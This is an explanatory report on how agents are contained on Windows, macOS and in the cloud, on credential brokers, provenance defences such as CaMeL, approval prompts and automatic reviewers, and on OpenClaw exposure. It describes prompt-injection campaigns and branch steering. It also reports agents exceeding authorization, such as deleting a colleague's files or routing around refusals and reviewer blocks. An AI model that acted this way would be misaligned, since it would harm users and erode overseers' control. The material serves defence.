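Windows has long kept people's files apart on a shared computer by giving each person an account, and in October 2025 Microsoft extended the idea to agents. Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) describes a preview of Copilot Actions, an agent that clicks and types in the user's programs but runs under its own account. The user can share files with that account as they would with another person's account on the same computer. Agents also need a digital signature from a trusted source, so that Microsoft can block one that proves malicious.

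The agent works in an "agent workspace", a second Windows session with its own desktop, where it has only a limited view of what the user is doing. Windows treats the agent as a second user. Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) lists as a known problem that shutting down the computer while Copilot is working can trigger the warning "someone else is still using this PC".

In the user's profile, the agent can get read and write access to six folders: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. At first, enabling the feature granted this access. Since December 2025, preview versions of Windows have asked for consent, and the user can let each agent always have access, ask every time, or never have access. The choice applies to all six folders together, so a user who wants help with one spreadsheet in Documents also gives the agent access to their Pictures folder,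 unless they manually share a single folder with the agent's account.

The agent can also use programs installed for all users and folders open to all users. The user's browser sessions are in another part of the profile, so the agent doesn't inherit them. This separation probably protects the user more than the folder limits do, given how much damage an agent can do in a signed-in mailbox. But if the task requires a website with a login, somebody has to sign in inside the workspace, and then the agent can use that account.

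The feature is off by default. Only an administrator can turn it on, and doing so turns it on for everyone who uses the computer. Microsoft built the workspace on boundaries that it has promised to defend, so it treats a way to bypass them as a security flaw to fix.

### From a single process to a cloud desktop

*Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) describes a wider range of options that Microsoft announced in June 2026. Most are part of Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC). A developer or an employer's IT department lists the files and network addresses an agent may use. The agent can't change this list, and MXC enforces it with a suitable kind of container.

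| Option | What it separates | What still crosses | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent workspace | the agent's account and desktop from the user's | the six folders, if allowed, and anything open to all users | experimental preview in December 2025 |
| Process isolation | one program from files and addresses not on the list | everything on the list | released in October 2026 |
| Session isolation | the agent's account, desktop, clipboard and input from the user's | shared files and permitted network traffic | part of the October release |
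| Micro-VM | the agent's code from the core of the user's operating system | folders, data and credentials that someone passes in | still experimental in October |
| Windows 365 for Agents | the agent's whole computer from the user's | every account and company system the agent can use from there | on general sale since the first half of 2026 |

Process isolation is the lightest option. Microsoft's example for the October release is an agent that has to update a website. The agent may read and change the site's files, but it may only read the live server's configuration. If it tries to change the configuration as the quickest way to finish, MXC blocks the change. GitHub's command-line version of Copilot uses process isolation for code that the model writes, and OpenClaw can now run inside MXC on Windows.

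The protection a container provides depends on which parts of the agent run inside it. Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows* describes an agent that runs in the user's session, while its code and tool calls can run in containers. A limit on the agent's scripts would not affect its clicks in the user's open browser.

The June version was also much weaker than the announcement suggested. In notes published with the code, Microsoft warned that some of the generated policies were too permissive and that nobody should yet treat them as security boundaries. The announcement described limits on network domains, but the Windows version couldn't yet filter network addresses or block individual folders. Microsoft declared MXC ready for general use on 7 October. CodeReport Global's *Microsoft MXC 1.0* (2026), a guide for developers, includes an example that denies a program all outgoing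 connections. It advises readers to confirm that their chosen container enforces the rules they set, because support varies between systems.

Employers got central control later. On 9 October, Millward (2026) reported in *Microsoft’s AI-Powered Windows Strategy* that policies for MXC would "soon" come to Intune, Microsoft's service for managing company computers. By 20 November, Nair (2026) was explaining them to administrators in *MXC Containment Policies To Control AI Agent Permissions And Access*. Linux containers on Windows, another item on Microsoft's June list, became generally available at the end of September. According to Pogorelec (2026), in *WSL containers are generally available on Windows*, administrators can use Intune to disable these containers or restrict them to approved sources.

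Like the workspace, session isolation gives the agent its own account, and Windows records the agent's activity under that identity. These records help an employer find out whether a person or an agent deleted a file on the computer. They don't help a website tell the two apart when the agent signs in as the user.

Processes and sessions share the core of the operating system with everything else on the machine, so a flaw in that core could let an agent out. Microsoft acknowledges that language models are getting better at escaping sandboxes and proposes micro-VMs for riskier work. A micro-VM is a small virtual machine with its own core, and the processor helps enforce its separation from the rest of the machine. It starts faster and uses less memory than a full virtual machine.

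Windows 365 for Agents moves the work to a desktop in a data centre. In June Microsoft wrote that if an attacker compromises such an agent, the impact is "contained to a disposable cloud instance". This protects the user's laptop, but it protects the user's work less. Microsoft's *Windows 365 at Ignite 2026* (2026) explains that companies want these desktops because important work happens in programs that hold sensitive data and require a company login. An agent signed in to the payroll system can damage the payroll just as easily from a disposable desktop. In November Microsoft also began to preview access to programs on a company's own premises, and announced a private preview of cloud desktops that persist between tasks. Both make the product more useful, but the first gives the agent access to more programs, and the second gives up some of the protection of starting each task on a fresh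 desktop.

### Permissions on the Mac

macOS grants permissions to each app separately, by type of access. Full Disk Access lets an app read almost every file on the Mac, including the data of other apps such as Mail and Messages. The Accessibility permission, which Apple created for aids such as screen readers, lets an app read and operate the windows of other apps. An agent that operates a Mac by clicking needs Accessibility but may not need Full Disk Access.

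Refusing an agent Full Disk Access gives only partial protection if the agent has Accessibility permission. The agent can't open the files in which Mail stores messages, but it can read the same messages in Mail's window. The user can't limit Accessibility to one program or task, and it stays on until somebody turns it off.

Apple has recently changed who decides whether an app gets the Accessibility permission. Employers used to be able to grant it on company Macs without asking the user. In *Supported mechanism to provision Accessibility for an MDM-managed security agent*, a 2026 discussion on Apple's developer forum, developers of security software reported that this no longer worked as before in the test versions of macOS 27. Apple's documented replacement asks the user, with "Allow" already selected, and the user can decline. An Apple engineer called the change deliberate and wrote,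 "We really want the user to be in control here."

The details changed between test versions. Late in the test period, developers reported that an employer could again switch the permission on, but the user could switch it off. By then Apple had renamed it "Device Control and Data Access", which describes more plainly what an agent gets. One developer who tested the fifth version found that employers could still grant Full Disk Access centrally.

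The new rule protects employees from software they don't want on their screens, possibly including an agent. It also lets them switch off a program the employer relies on to monitor agents.

### Tokens and passwords the model never sees

Sandboxes and Mac permissions limit what an assistant can do on the computer. As CodeReport Global points out, a sandbox can't control whether a signed-in GitHub account is allowed to change a project, so that limit has to be set on the credentials or at the service.

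One method is to give the agent a token instead of a password. A token can carry limited permissions, such as reading a calendar without changing it, and can expire soon after the task. The 2012 internet standard for the most common kind, by Michael Jones and Dick Hardt, recommends that tokens expire within an hour. Expiry helps most against a thief who copies the token and tries to use it the next day. It does little to stop an agent that follows injected instructions while the token is still valid. It also gives little protection if the agent holds a second, longer-lived token for renewing the first. Connectors often hold one so that the user doesn't have to sign in again.

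A token's permissions can only be as specific as the service allows. Google offers separate permissions for reading Gmail and for sending from it, but the permission to write drafts also covers sending. A user therefore can't rely on the token alone to let an agent draft emails but not send them.

Microsoft came to a similar view of long-lived access with an agent that helps keep cloud services running. *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* (Jaloza, 2026) reports that human review made the agent safer but less autonomous, while standing credentials, which remain valid between tasks, preserved its autonomy but increased the risk. The developers decided to move control out of the model and into the software around it.

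For websites that accept only a password, a credential broker can keep the password from the model. The agent opens the login page and asks the broker to sign in. The broker, usually a password manager, checks the site's address, gets the user's permission and fills in the password itself. *Claude can now enter all your passwords for you* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that Claude gained the ability to sign in this way in July 2026, through the password manager 1Password. OpenAI's cloud browser and Meta's Muse keep passwords from the model in other ways.

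A broker removes the serious risk that the agent will reveal a password an attacker could later use elsewhere, because the agent never has the password. The address check also helps if a link has led the agent to a fake copy of the user's bank site, because a password manager normally fills in a password only on the site it was saved for.

Once the broker has signed in, though, the agent has an open session. Suppose the user in the train example lets a broker sign the agent in to webmail so it can find the invitation. The password is safe, but the agent can now read, forward and delete every message in the mailbox. The broker doesn't monitor what the agent does after sign-in.

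A broker can do more if it stays between the agent and the service. Anthropic described one in October 2025 for the web version of Claude Code, its programming agent. The agent works in a sandbox that holds no key to the user's code on GitHub. Its requests go through a separate program, which checks, for example, that the agent is changing only the agreed branch, and then adds the key. The program can check these requests because they have a fixed format. Clicks in a webmail window are much harder to check, since a click that opens a message looks almost the same as one that deletes it.

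### Tracking where data came from

These limits don't distinguish an email the user wanted from one sent because of an outsider's text. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, presents CaMeL, a design that makes this distinction by tracking where each piece of data came from.

CaMeL uses two models and an interpreter, which is an ordinary program. The first model receives the user's request, but not the contents of emails, files or web pages, and writes a short piece of code for the whole task. The second model extracts details from the untrusted material but has no tools, so it can't act. The interpreter runs the code and records the origin of every value and who may see it. Before each action, it checks these records against rules that people wrote in advance.

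In one of the paper's examples, a user asks the agent to send Bob a document he requested at the last meeting. Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. The first model writes code to find the notes, extract these two details, fetch the document and send it. The interpreter fetches the notes and passes them to the second model, which returns an address and a document name. The interpreter marks both as coming from the notes, then fetches the document and the list of people allowed to read it. Bob's address is on that list, so if the second model returned his address, the interpreter sends the email.

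Suppose an outsider has tampered with the notes. An added instruction to delete files has no effect, because the code has no step that deletes anything. If the outsider has replaced Bob's address with another, the second model may well return the wrong address. But that address isn't on the document's list, so the interpreter stops and can ask the user. However, if the outsider has changed only the document's name, to that of another document Bob is allowed to read, the email passes the check and Bob gets the wrong file.

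On AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks, an agent protected by CaMeL completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. The protected agent also used almost three times as much text, which makes each task slower and more expensive.

Agents that work through the screen lose much more performance. CaMeL writes its plan before looking at anything untrusted, whereas an agent at a screen normally chooses each click after seeing the result of the last. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster et al., 2026) adapts the design by having the planning model write all the steps in advance, with branches for what might appear, such as a pop-up that needs closing. On OSWorld, leading models kept at most 57% of their performance, so an agent that would otherwise complete 70% of tasks would complete at most about 40%. Some small open models improved by up to 19%, perhaps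 because they plan badly on their own.

An outsider who can't add steps to the plan may still influence which branch the agent takes. In this attack, which the paper calls "branch steering", the outsider changes how a page looks so that the agent follows a path that is in the plan but wrong for the situation. The design needs further defences against it.

Simpler designs check each action without tracking the data behind it. *Progent* (Shi and colleagues, 2025) lets developers write rules about which tools an agent may use and with what values. For the trip to York, a rule could allow payments only to the rail company and only up to £80. In the paper's first version, such rules cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 41.2% to 2.2%. A language model can also write the rules, which saves work, but any mistake it makes becomes part of the limit. The server in Hossen's study worked on the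 same principle, refusing any change that the user's task hadn't authorized.

Website owners can state limits too. *Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (2026) proposes a small file in which a site lists what agents may do there, such as searching but not buying. Like the older robots.txt file, it depends on developers' cooperation. A developer can build the harness to enforce the file's limits on the model, but other developers can ignore the file. The limits protect the site's interests, which may differ from the user's, as in Amazon's dispute with Perplexity. The proposal appeals to sites mainly because they could block agents that break the rules and admit the rest.

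### Rolling back

Software can also limit damage after the fact. A user can save a snapshot, which is a copy of the computer's state, and return to it later, just as benchmark developers reset their machines after every attempt. A temporary sandbox is simpler still, because the user copies out the finished work and discards everything else. The user then has to check only the copied work, which can still contain errors such as a wrong total in a spreadsheet.

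A snapshot covers only the machine or disk it was taken from, so it can't undo sent emails or payments, or restore messages that the agent deleted from an online mailbox. If the agent deletes files from a folder that synchronizes with a cloud service, the service may already have deleted them from the user's other devices. The user then needs the service's own recycle bin or version history. Despite its name, System Restore in Windows restores only system files and settings and leaves personal documents unchanged.

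If an agent overwrites a file on Monday and the user notices on Thursday, restoring the whole machine from Monday morning's snapshot also discards three days of other work. Restoring only the overwritten file is better, if the user knows which one the agent changed. A log of the agent's actions would show that, but it must be stored elsewhere, because restoring the snapshot would erase a log kept on the machine.

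Rollback can even cause a new mistake. Suppose the agent buys the ticket to York and then damages some files, so the user restores the machine to its state before the purchase. The rail company still has the money, but the machine no longer has a record of the booking. If the agent starts the task again, it may buy a second ticket. It should check the account at the rail company before repeating anything.

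In the earlier example, five of the task's 100 steps are irreversible. Even if a rollback repaired every mistake on the other 95, one run in twenty would still have a mistake that nobody can undo.

### Harm within the permissions

All these limits permit any harmful act that falls within the task's permissions. The agent in Microsoft's example can't change the live server's configuration, but it has to be able to change the website's files, so it can delete a page, publish the wrong price or introduce a security flaw without breaking the policy. The policy also lets it read the configuration, so if the code is allowed to contact outside addresses, it could send the configuration to one of them.

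Narrower limits leave less room for this, but they also block more useful work, such as fetching the rail site's confirmation code from the mailbox. If the user responds by granting access to all mail, the limit has achieved little. A service can sometimes offer a more precise permission, such as reading messages from one sender, but most current permissions are much broader.

The payment rule for the York trip would stop an £800 purchase, but it would allow a £60 ticket for Wednesday when the meeting is on Tuesday. Another rule could compare the ticket with the calendar, if somebody had anticipated that mistake. Otherwise, someone who knows the meeting date has to check the booking before the agent pays.

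## Asking the user for approval

The usual way to have the user check an action is an approval prompt, in which the agent pauses and asks the user to allow or refuse it. The prompt can catch mistakes that no rule covers, because the user has information the software lacks. But this works only if the agent asks at the right moment and the user reads the question before answering.

### Forms of permission

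The simplest arrangement is to ask the user before each action. When Anthropic launched Claude Code, the agent could read files freely but needed approval to change a file, run a command or use the network, according to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*. The harness enforced this, so the model couldn't skip the question. ChatGPT agent instead relied on its model, which OpenAI trained to ask for confirmation before completing a purchase, sending an email or otherwise changing something in the outside world. Training can cover clicks on a web page, which a program can't easily sort into harmless and risky, but a trained model sometimes fails to ask.

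To avoid answering the same question repeatedly, a user can give standing permission for a website, an application or a type of command. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that OpenAI's programming agent Codex and GitHub's command-line Copilot distinguish between approving one action and granting broader permission for a session or longer. For agents that operate the screen, users often grant permission by application, so approving the mail program lets the agent use every button in it.

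An agent can also present a plan and ask for approval once, before it starts. This suits long tasks that users don't want to watch. But the agent writes the plan before it knows what it will find. If the plan is to book the 8:15 train to York and that train is sold out, the user's approval doesn't cover a different booking, and the agent would have to ask again.

"Watch mode" paused ChatGPT agent whenever the user became inactive or left the conversation. It turned on when the agent used its visual browser in a sensitive setting, such as a signed-in mailbox or bank account, and stayed on for the rest of the task. Watch mode ensures that somebody is present, but not that they are paying attention, and the user can no longer leave the agent to work alone.

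When a task requires a password, the agent can stop while the user takes over the keyboard and signs in. The agent then continues in the signed-in account.

### How often ChatGPT agent asked

In tests before its July 2025 release, ChatGPT agent asked for confirmation before 91.0% of the actions that called for it. The two versions of Operator, an older agent, did so at about the same rate (90.8% and 92.1%).

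If the agent asks before each action that needs approval with a probability of 91%, independently of the others, it asks before all of ten such actions only 39% of the time (0.91¹⁰). OpenAI cautions that 91.0% understates the true rate because many of the apparent failures were errors in the test. If half of them were, the true rate would be 95.5%, and the chance that the agent takes at least one of the ten actions without asking would fall from 61% to 37%.

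The agent did much better on the critical kinds of action OpenAI tested. It asked before 100.0% of financial transactions, 100.0% of changes to permissions (such as who can open a shared document) and 99.9% of high-stakes messages. At 99.9%, there is about a 1% chance that the agent sends at least one of ten messages without asking. OpenAI doesn't give the number of trials, so it is hard to know how rare failures are in the two categories that scored 100.0%. OpenAI also tested by hand eight tasks in which the agent might have shared sensitive data by mistake. The agent passed all eight, which is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 31%.

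These rates don't count unnecessary questions, so an agent that asked before every click would score 100%. They also don't show whether users gave the right answer.

### What people do with the prompts

Most of the evidence on how users answer approval requests comes from programmers. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission prompts, and its later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a figure of 97%. Most of these requests are probably for harmless commands that a careful user would also approve, so the high rates alone don't prove carelessness. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented, but this doesn't show that they notice danger, since they may just prefer another approach.

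An experiment that Anthropic commissioned provides more direct evidence. A research vendor had 1,053 paid professional testers do programming work in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

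Researchers call this decline approval fatigue, the habit of allowing requests without reading them because there are so many. The testers had less to lose than people working on their own projects, so the rate in ordinary work may be higher than 13.6%. Low stakes don't explain why the rate fell as the number of prompts grew, but testers who saw the command late may also have been tired of the session itself.

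Many users stop the prompts. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users had ever turned off permission checks or chosen "don't ask again" for terminal commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of the company's staff had allowed every command beginning with "python". A Python script can do almost anything, so this rule permits far more than it appears to.

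*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and finds that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had set the agent to proceed without asking. In 31, the approval prompt didn't give the user enough information to judge the action (some reports fall into both groups). For example, a prompt may show a command that runs a script but not which files the script will delete. Because the paper's sample includes only reported problems, these figures don't measure how often approval fails.

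Better prompts might help with the second problem. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends showing whether the user could undo the action. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes a prompt that links the pending action to earlier ones and shows their combined consequence. This matters when every step looks harmless. Opening a salary file and attaching a file to a message are both routine, but a user who sees only the final request to send may not realize that the attachment contains salaries.

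This problem is harder for people who don't program. Anthropic argues that an office worker shouldn't have to judge terminal commands, and gives this as a reason for running Claude Cowork's code in a virtual machine instead of relying on approval. A question such as "Buy this ticket for £60?" needs no technical knowledge, so office workers might do better with prompts about purchases and messages than the testers did with commands, but the experiment can't show whether they would.

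### How supervision changes with experience

Experienced users of Claude Code approve fewer individual actions than new users do, but interrupt the agent more often. According to The Decoder's report on Anthropic's study of its usage records, new users run the agent with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people who have used it for roughly 750 sessions. Interruptions rose over the same range from about 5% to 9% of turns. Anthropic interprets this as people moving from checking each step to intervening when the agent goes off course.

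That interpretation may be too generous. Evidence from the software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that people can keep approving actions out of habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving, without trusting the agent more. Experienced users may also have more occasions to interrupt because they attempt harder tasks. Interruption works only if someone notices the problem in time. A user can stop an agent that is editing the wrong document, but a payment has already gone through by the time the user sees it on the screen.

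Refusing a request doesn't always restore the user's control either. After one practitioner refused several requests, the agent continued using another method, and the practitioner couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the limit.

A sandbox lets developers safely drop many prompts, because the agent doesn't need permission for actions that can't affect anything outside the sandbox. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that sandboxing reduced prompts by 84% in the company's internal use. At that rate, 50 prompts in a session would become eight, and the user would be less likely to reach the point where the testers had almost stopped refusing.

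### What people want from a computer-use agent

*Mapping the Design Space of User Experience for Computer Use Agents* (Cheng, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Apple and Carnegie Mellon University, examined when people would want an agent to stop. The 20 participants came from a large technology company and included engineers, designers and product managers. All had used computer-use agents, seen demonstrations or read about them. They gave instructions to what they believed was an agent on a holiday-rental or shopping website, while a researcher in another room secretly moved the pointer. Some tasks went well, but in others the supposed agent chose the wrong option, got stuck, or was about to spend money or contact someone.

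The participants consistently wanted the agent to ask before doing anything irreversible, but didn't want to confirm every step. One wanted it to sign in, add the payment method and fill in the rest, then stop before the final click. Another thought people would soon let an agent pay for pizza without asking, but would hesitate over larger sums. Familiarity also mattered. A participant who had never registered a bus card wanted to go through the process step by step, even though little was at stake.

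They disagreed about when the agent should show a plan. Some always wanted to see one, to check that the agent had understood them, while others thought plans were useful only for long, risky or unfamiliar tasks. Several wanted the agent to point out the risky steps in advance and report any later change to the plan.

Most participants didn't expect to watch an agent closely in real life, because an agent they had to watch would save them little time. One said the interrupt button was "definitely not enough" if the user wasn't looking at the screen. Participants also suggested dimming the screen or giving the agent's pointer a different colour to make clear who was in control after a takeover.

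The participants were a small group of people who work in technology, and they encountered a simulated agent in a single session. Their answers describe what they wanted before repeated approval requests could tire them. Someone who asks for a pause before every purchase may still approve one without reading it after dozens of requests.

### How automatic reviewers decide

AI companies have responded to approval fatigue by letting automatic reviewers decide instead of the user. In Claude Code's auto mode, actions that only read information go ahead without review, as do edits inside the project folder, which the user can inspect and reverse later. Most other actions, including terminal commands and requests to websites, go to the reviewer.

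Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the material it has read. The agent therefore can't talk the reviewer into approving something, and hostile text on a web page doesn't reach the reviewer directly. A separate probe scans that text before the agent reads it. But with this restriction, if the agent cancels a job by its number, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked the number up or made it up.

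The review has two stages. The first is a quick check that leans towards blocking but still passes most actions. If it flags an action, the model reviews the same information again, this time reasoning before it decides. A blocked action doesn't normally interrupt the user. The agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

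OpenAI's Auto-review is a separate agent that approves or refuses requests to act outside Codex's sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate it with 10,000 actions from internal use, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval. Under manual approval, each of the other 720 would have interrupted someone. Auto-review allowed 713 of them and refused seven. Codex found another way to continue after four refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

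Requests to let a computer-use agent operate an application on the screen still go to the user rather than to auto-review, according to OpenAI's developer help page *Auto-review*.

### Misses and false alarms

A reviewer can miss a harmful action or block one the user wanted. The rates vary enormously from test to test.

| Test | Reviewer | Harmful or unauthorized actions missed | Acceptable actions blocked |
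|---|---|---|---|
| Real actions by Anthropic staff's agents | early auto mode | 17% of 52 | 0.4% of 10,000 |
| Artificial data-theft attempts | early auto mode | 5.7% of 1,000 | not measured |
| Dangerous commands shown to paid testers | auto mode | 11% of 1,053 | not measured |
| Artificial cases of an agent exceeding its task | Auto-review | 9.7% | not measured |
| Artificial prompt-injection cases | Auto-review | 0.7% | not measured |
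| Outside test on server and software maintenance | auto mode | 54% of 24 | 37% of 52 |
| Outside test on server and software maintenance | Auto-review | 93% of 84 | 10% of 116 |

The 17% comes from 52 real cases in which an agent, trying to solve the user's problem, went further than the user had authorized. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%, given sampling error. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a request to "clean up" some work doesn't authorize an agent to overwrite the work's history.

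Auto-review's 0.7% miss rate covers only attempts to run outside code, steal secrets or upload data. When Trębacz and colleagues included attacks that deleted or altered data, the rate rose to 9.8%, although they considered many of these cases too minor to block. They also report that testers tricked Auto-review into approving commands, and warn against treating it as a guarantee.

In tests Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, 19.0% of injection attempts succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol when Codex had full access, and 5.8% when it used Auto-review. The sandbox and the reviewer together stopped roughly seven in ten of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. No attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded without it, so the test is weak evidence of how much protection auto mode adds. Anthropic notes that OpenAI has since updated Auto-review.

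The outside test in the last two rows is much less favourable. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on jobs such as restarting services and deleting old files, each with a defined set of permitted changes. Auto mode blocked 46% of the actions outside that set and 37% of those inside it. Auto-review blocked 7% and 10%, respectively. Neither difference was statistically significant, so the reviewers did little better than blocking actions at random.

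The main reason was missing information. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old files from a series of experiments, but didn't say to delete only the user's own. The agent proposed deleting a colleague's files, and the reviewer approved. Across the two products in the table and a third, Qwen Code, 132 of the 143 unauthorized actions broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. The test is harsh in this respect, but people often leave out such details.

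Yang and colleagues then added one sentence to each request stating what the agent could change. The products' reviewers now missed between 8% and 26% of the same unauthorized actions, and blocked only 2% to 3% of the permitted ones. Switching to a stronger model had not helped as much. Claude Opus 5.5 appeared to succeed only because it refused to answer, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. When the agents repeated the tasks with the extra sentence, they proposed no unauthorized actions in 384 runs. A user can therefore prevent many errors before review by stating limits in the request, such as "only my own files" or "Tuesday, up to £80".

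### Asking more, asking less or not asking

The argument for frequent prompts is that the user may know things a reviewer doesn't. In Yang and colleagues' example, the person who made the request could have seen at once that the files belonged to someone else, but no reviewer had that information. However, a person who has already answered 50 prompts may not look at the next one, and frequent questions also push people to turn prompts off, which leaves them with no check.

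Asking only before irreversible actions saves the user's attention for the decisions that matter most. Apple's participants wanted this, and ChatGPT agent's near-perfect scores on payments and important messages suggest that a model can learn to recognize the obvious cases. Less obvious cases are harder. For example, OpenAI's confirmation policy reduced GPT-6 Astra's unauthorized transactions but not its data leaks.

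Anthropic's experiment provides the strongest argument for replacing the user's review. Auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers caught only six that auto mode missed, so adding their review to auto mode would have stopped almost no additional commands. Records of real use also favor auto mode. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, people chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work.

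Much of the disagreement is about whether to compare the reviewer with a careful user or an inattentive one. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably worse for someone who checks every action carefully, and still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to live systems. For most users, who are inattentive, auto mode is probably an improvement. In the earlier example of a task with five irreversible steps, each with a 1% risk of error, about 5% of runs contain a mistake that nobody can undo. A check that caught 13.6% of these mistakes, as the testers did, would reduce this only to about 4.2%. Catching 89%, as auto mode did, would reduce it to about 0.5%.

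That calculation makes the doubtful assumption that a reviewer is as good at noticing a ticket for the wrong day as it is at noticing a command that wipes a disk. A ticket for the wrong day looks like any other purchase, and a reviewer that can't see the user's calendar can't tell that the date is wrong. A user who sees the date in a single, clearly worded prompt has a better chance of catching the mistake. In late October 2026, Anthropic began making auto mode the default in most of its apps for individuals and small teams, although its published comparison of auto mode with human review covers only Claude Code.

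## Measurements of agents in everyday use

Anthropic's approval records come from people doing their own work. Other researchers have counted exposed installations, hostile web pages and mistakes in ordinary work sessions. To interpret such a count, a reader needs to know how the researchers found the cases and how many installations, pages or sessions they searched. The number searched is unknown for several of the best-known figures.

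### OpenClaw on the open internet

The owner of an OpenClaw agent can control it through a web page that, by default, only the machine running the agent can open. Some owners open the page to the whole internet, often on a rented cloud server, so they can reach their agent from anywhere. Security companies look for such pages by contacting addresses across the internet and checking whether the reply looks like OpenClaw.

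Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* reports 21,639 exposed installations on 31 January 2026, up from about 1,000 less than a week earlier. The search looked for the program's two previous names in page titles, so it would have missed pages that already used the name OpenClaw, adopted on 30 January. Cruz's *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))* reports that daily scans by the security company Bitsight found more than 30,000 distinct installations in 13 days. The scans covered only the program's default port, and the total counts an installation that ran for one day the same as one that ran for all 13.

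A third company, SecurityScorecard, found 40,214 installations at 28,663 internet addresses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*. A post on longform.social gives a later SecurityScorecard figure of 135,000 and a Censys count for the end of March. The most recent count, also from Censys, appears in ClawBeat's *Companies are building with AI* (2026), which summarizes an Axios story.

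| Counted by | Date in 2026 | Exposed installations | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Censys | 31 January | 21,639 | Censys |
| Bitsight | 27 January to 8 February | over 30,000 (cumulative) | Cruz |
| SecurityScorecard | early February | 40,214 | Infosecurity Magazine |
| SecurityScorecard | later in February | 135,000 | longform.social |
| Censys | 31 March | 63,070 | longform.social |
| Censys | October | over 54,000 | ClawBeat |

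The 135,000 and 63,070 figures come from companies that use different methods, so the drop doesn't mean that half the owners took their agents offline. The three Censys figures are easier to compare, and they suggest that exposure grew until spring and has since fallen slightly, provided the company's method stayed similar. None of the figures can be converted into a share of all OpenClaw users, because nobody knows how many people run the program. Its GitHub stars can't be used to count them, since many people who starred it may never have installed it.

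A stranger can reach the control page of an exposed installation but can't necessarily get in. Most of the installations Censys found required a token, although Cruz notes that OpenClaw accepted a single letter as a password and that versions from before the last name change could run without any login. Some exposed agents may also have had access to nothing valuable, since many owners were trying the program on a rented server and may not have connected a mailbox. Counts of exposed installations don't measure the risk of prompt injection, because an agent that no scan can find may still read a hostile email and follow its instructions.

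Estimates of how many installations had security flaws are harder to interpret. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that SecurityScorecard flagged 12,812 installations as open to remote code execution, so an outsider could run programs on the machine. That is 32% of the installations but 45% of the addresses. Both news reports also describe 63% of deployments as vulnerable, evidently in a broader sense. SecurityScorecard linked 549 installations, or 1.4%, to earlier breaches, but a breach may have happened before the owner installed OpenClaw.

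The best-known published flaw, CVE-2026-25253, allows remote code execution. In early February, SecurityScorecard had flagged fewer than half of exposed installations for any remote code execution flaw. This makes it unlikely that all 135,000 exposed installations were vulnerable to CVE-2026-25253, as ClawBeat's *Why Everyone Stopped Talking About OpenClaw?* (2026), a summary of a blog post, suggests.

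### Malicious add-ons and version 2.0

OpenClaw users can extend their agent with "skills", folders of instructions and code that other people publish. The owner installs a malicious skill and the agent uses it with all the access it already has, so an attack doesn't require an exposed control page. In February, a list of security news from SANS, a training organisation, included a report in which the security company Koi counted 341 malicious skills. In June, *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported more, including two that steal information from Macs.

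Koi's figure of 341 is the number of skills published. Researchers would need download figures to estimate how many people installed one, and records from those people's machines to establish what they lost. A single criminal can also publish the same program under dozens of names, so there may be far fewer separate attacks than skills.

The OpenClaw Foundation, which now runs the project, released version 2.0 at the end of August. According to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026), a summary of a review in The Register, the release added a store for passwords and keys and a sandbox for untrusted code. But the store doesn't encrypt its contents on the disk, and the sandbox is off unless the owner turns it on. Version 2.0 is also easier to install, which will probably bring in more owners who don't know that they should turn the sandbox on. The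 blog post about OpenClaw's decline credits version 2.0 with replacing uncontained execution with isolation, but this can be true only for owners who change the setting.

### Hostile instructions on live websites

Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, reports that the security company Zscaler documented two live campaigns in July in which attackers planted hostile text for AI agents on public web pages. In one, a site posing as software documentation tried to make programming agents pay $3 in cryptocurrency for a worthless licence. In the other, a site imitating a cryptocurrency service tried to make agents treat it as the genuine one. In both, the attackers manipulated search results to make agents more likely to find the pages.

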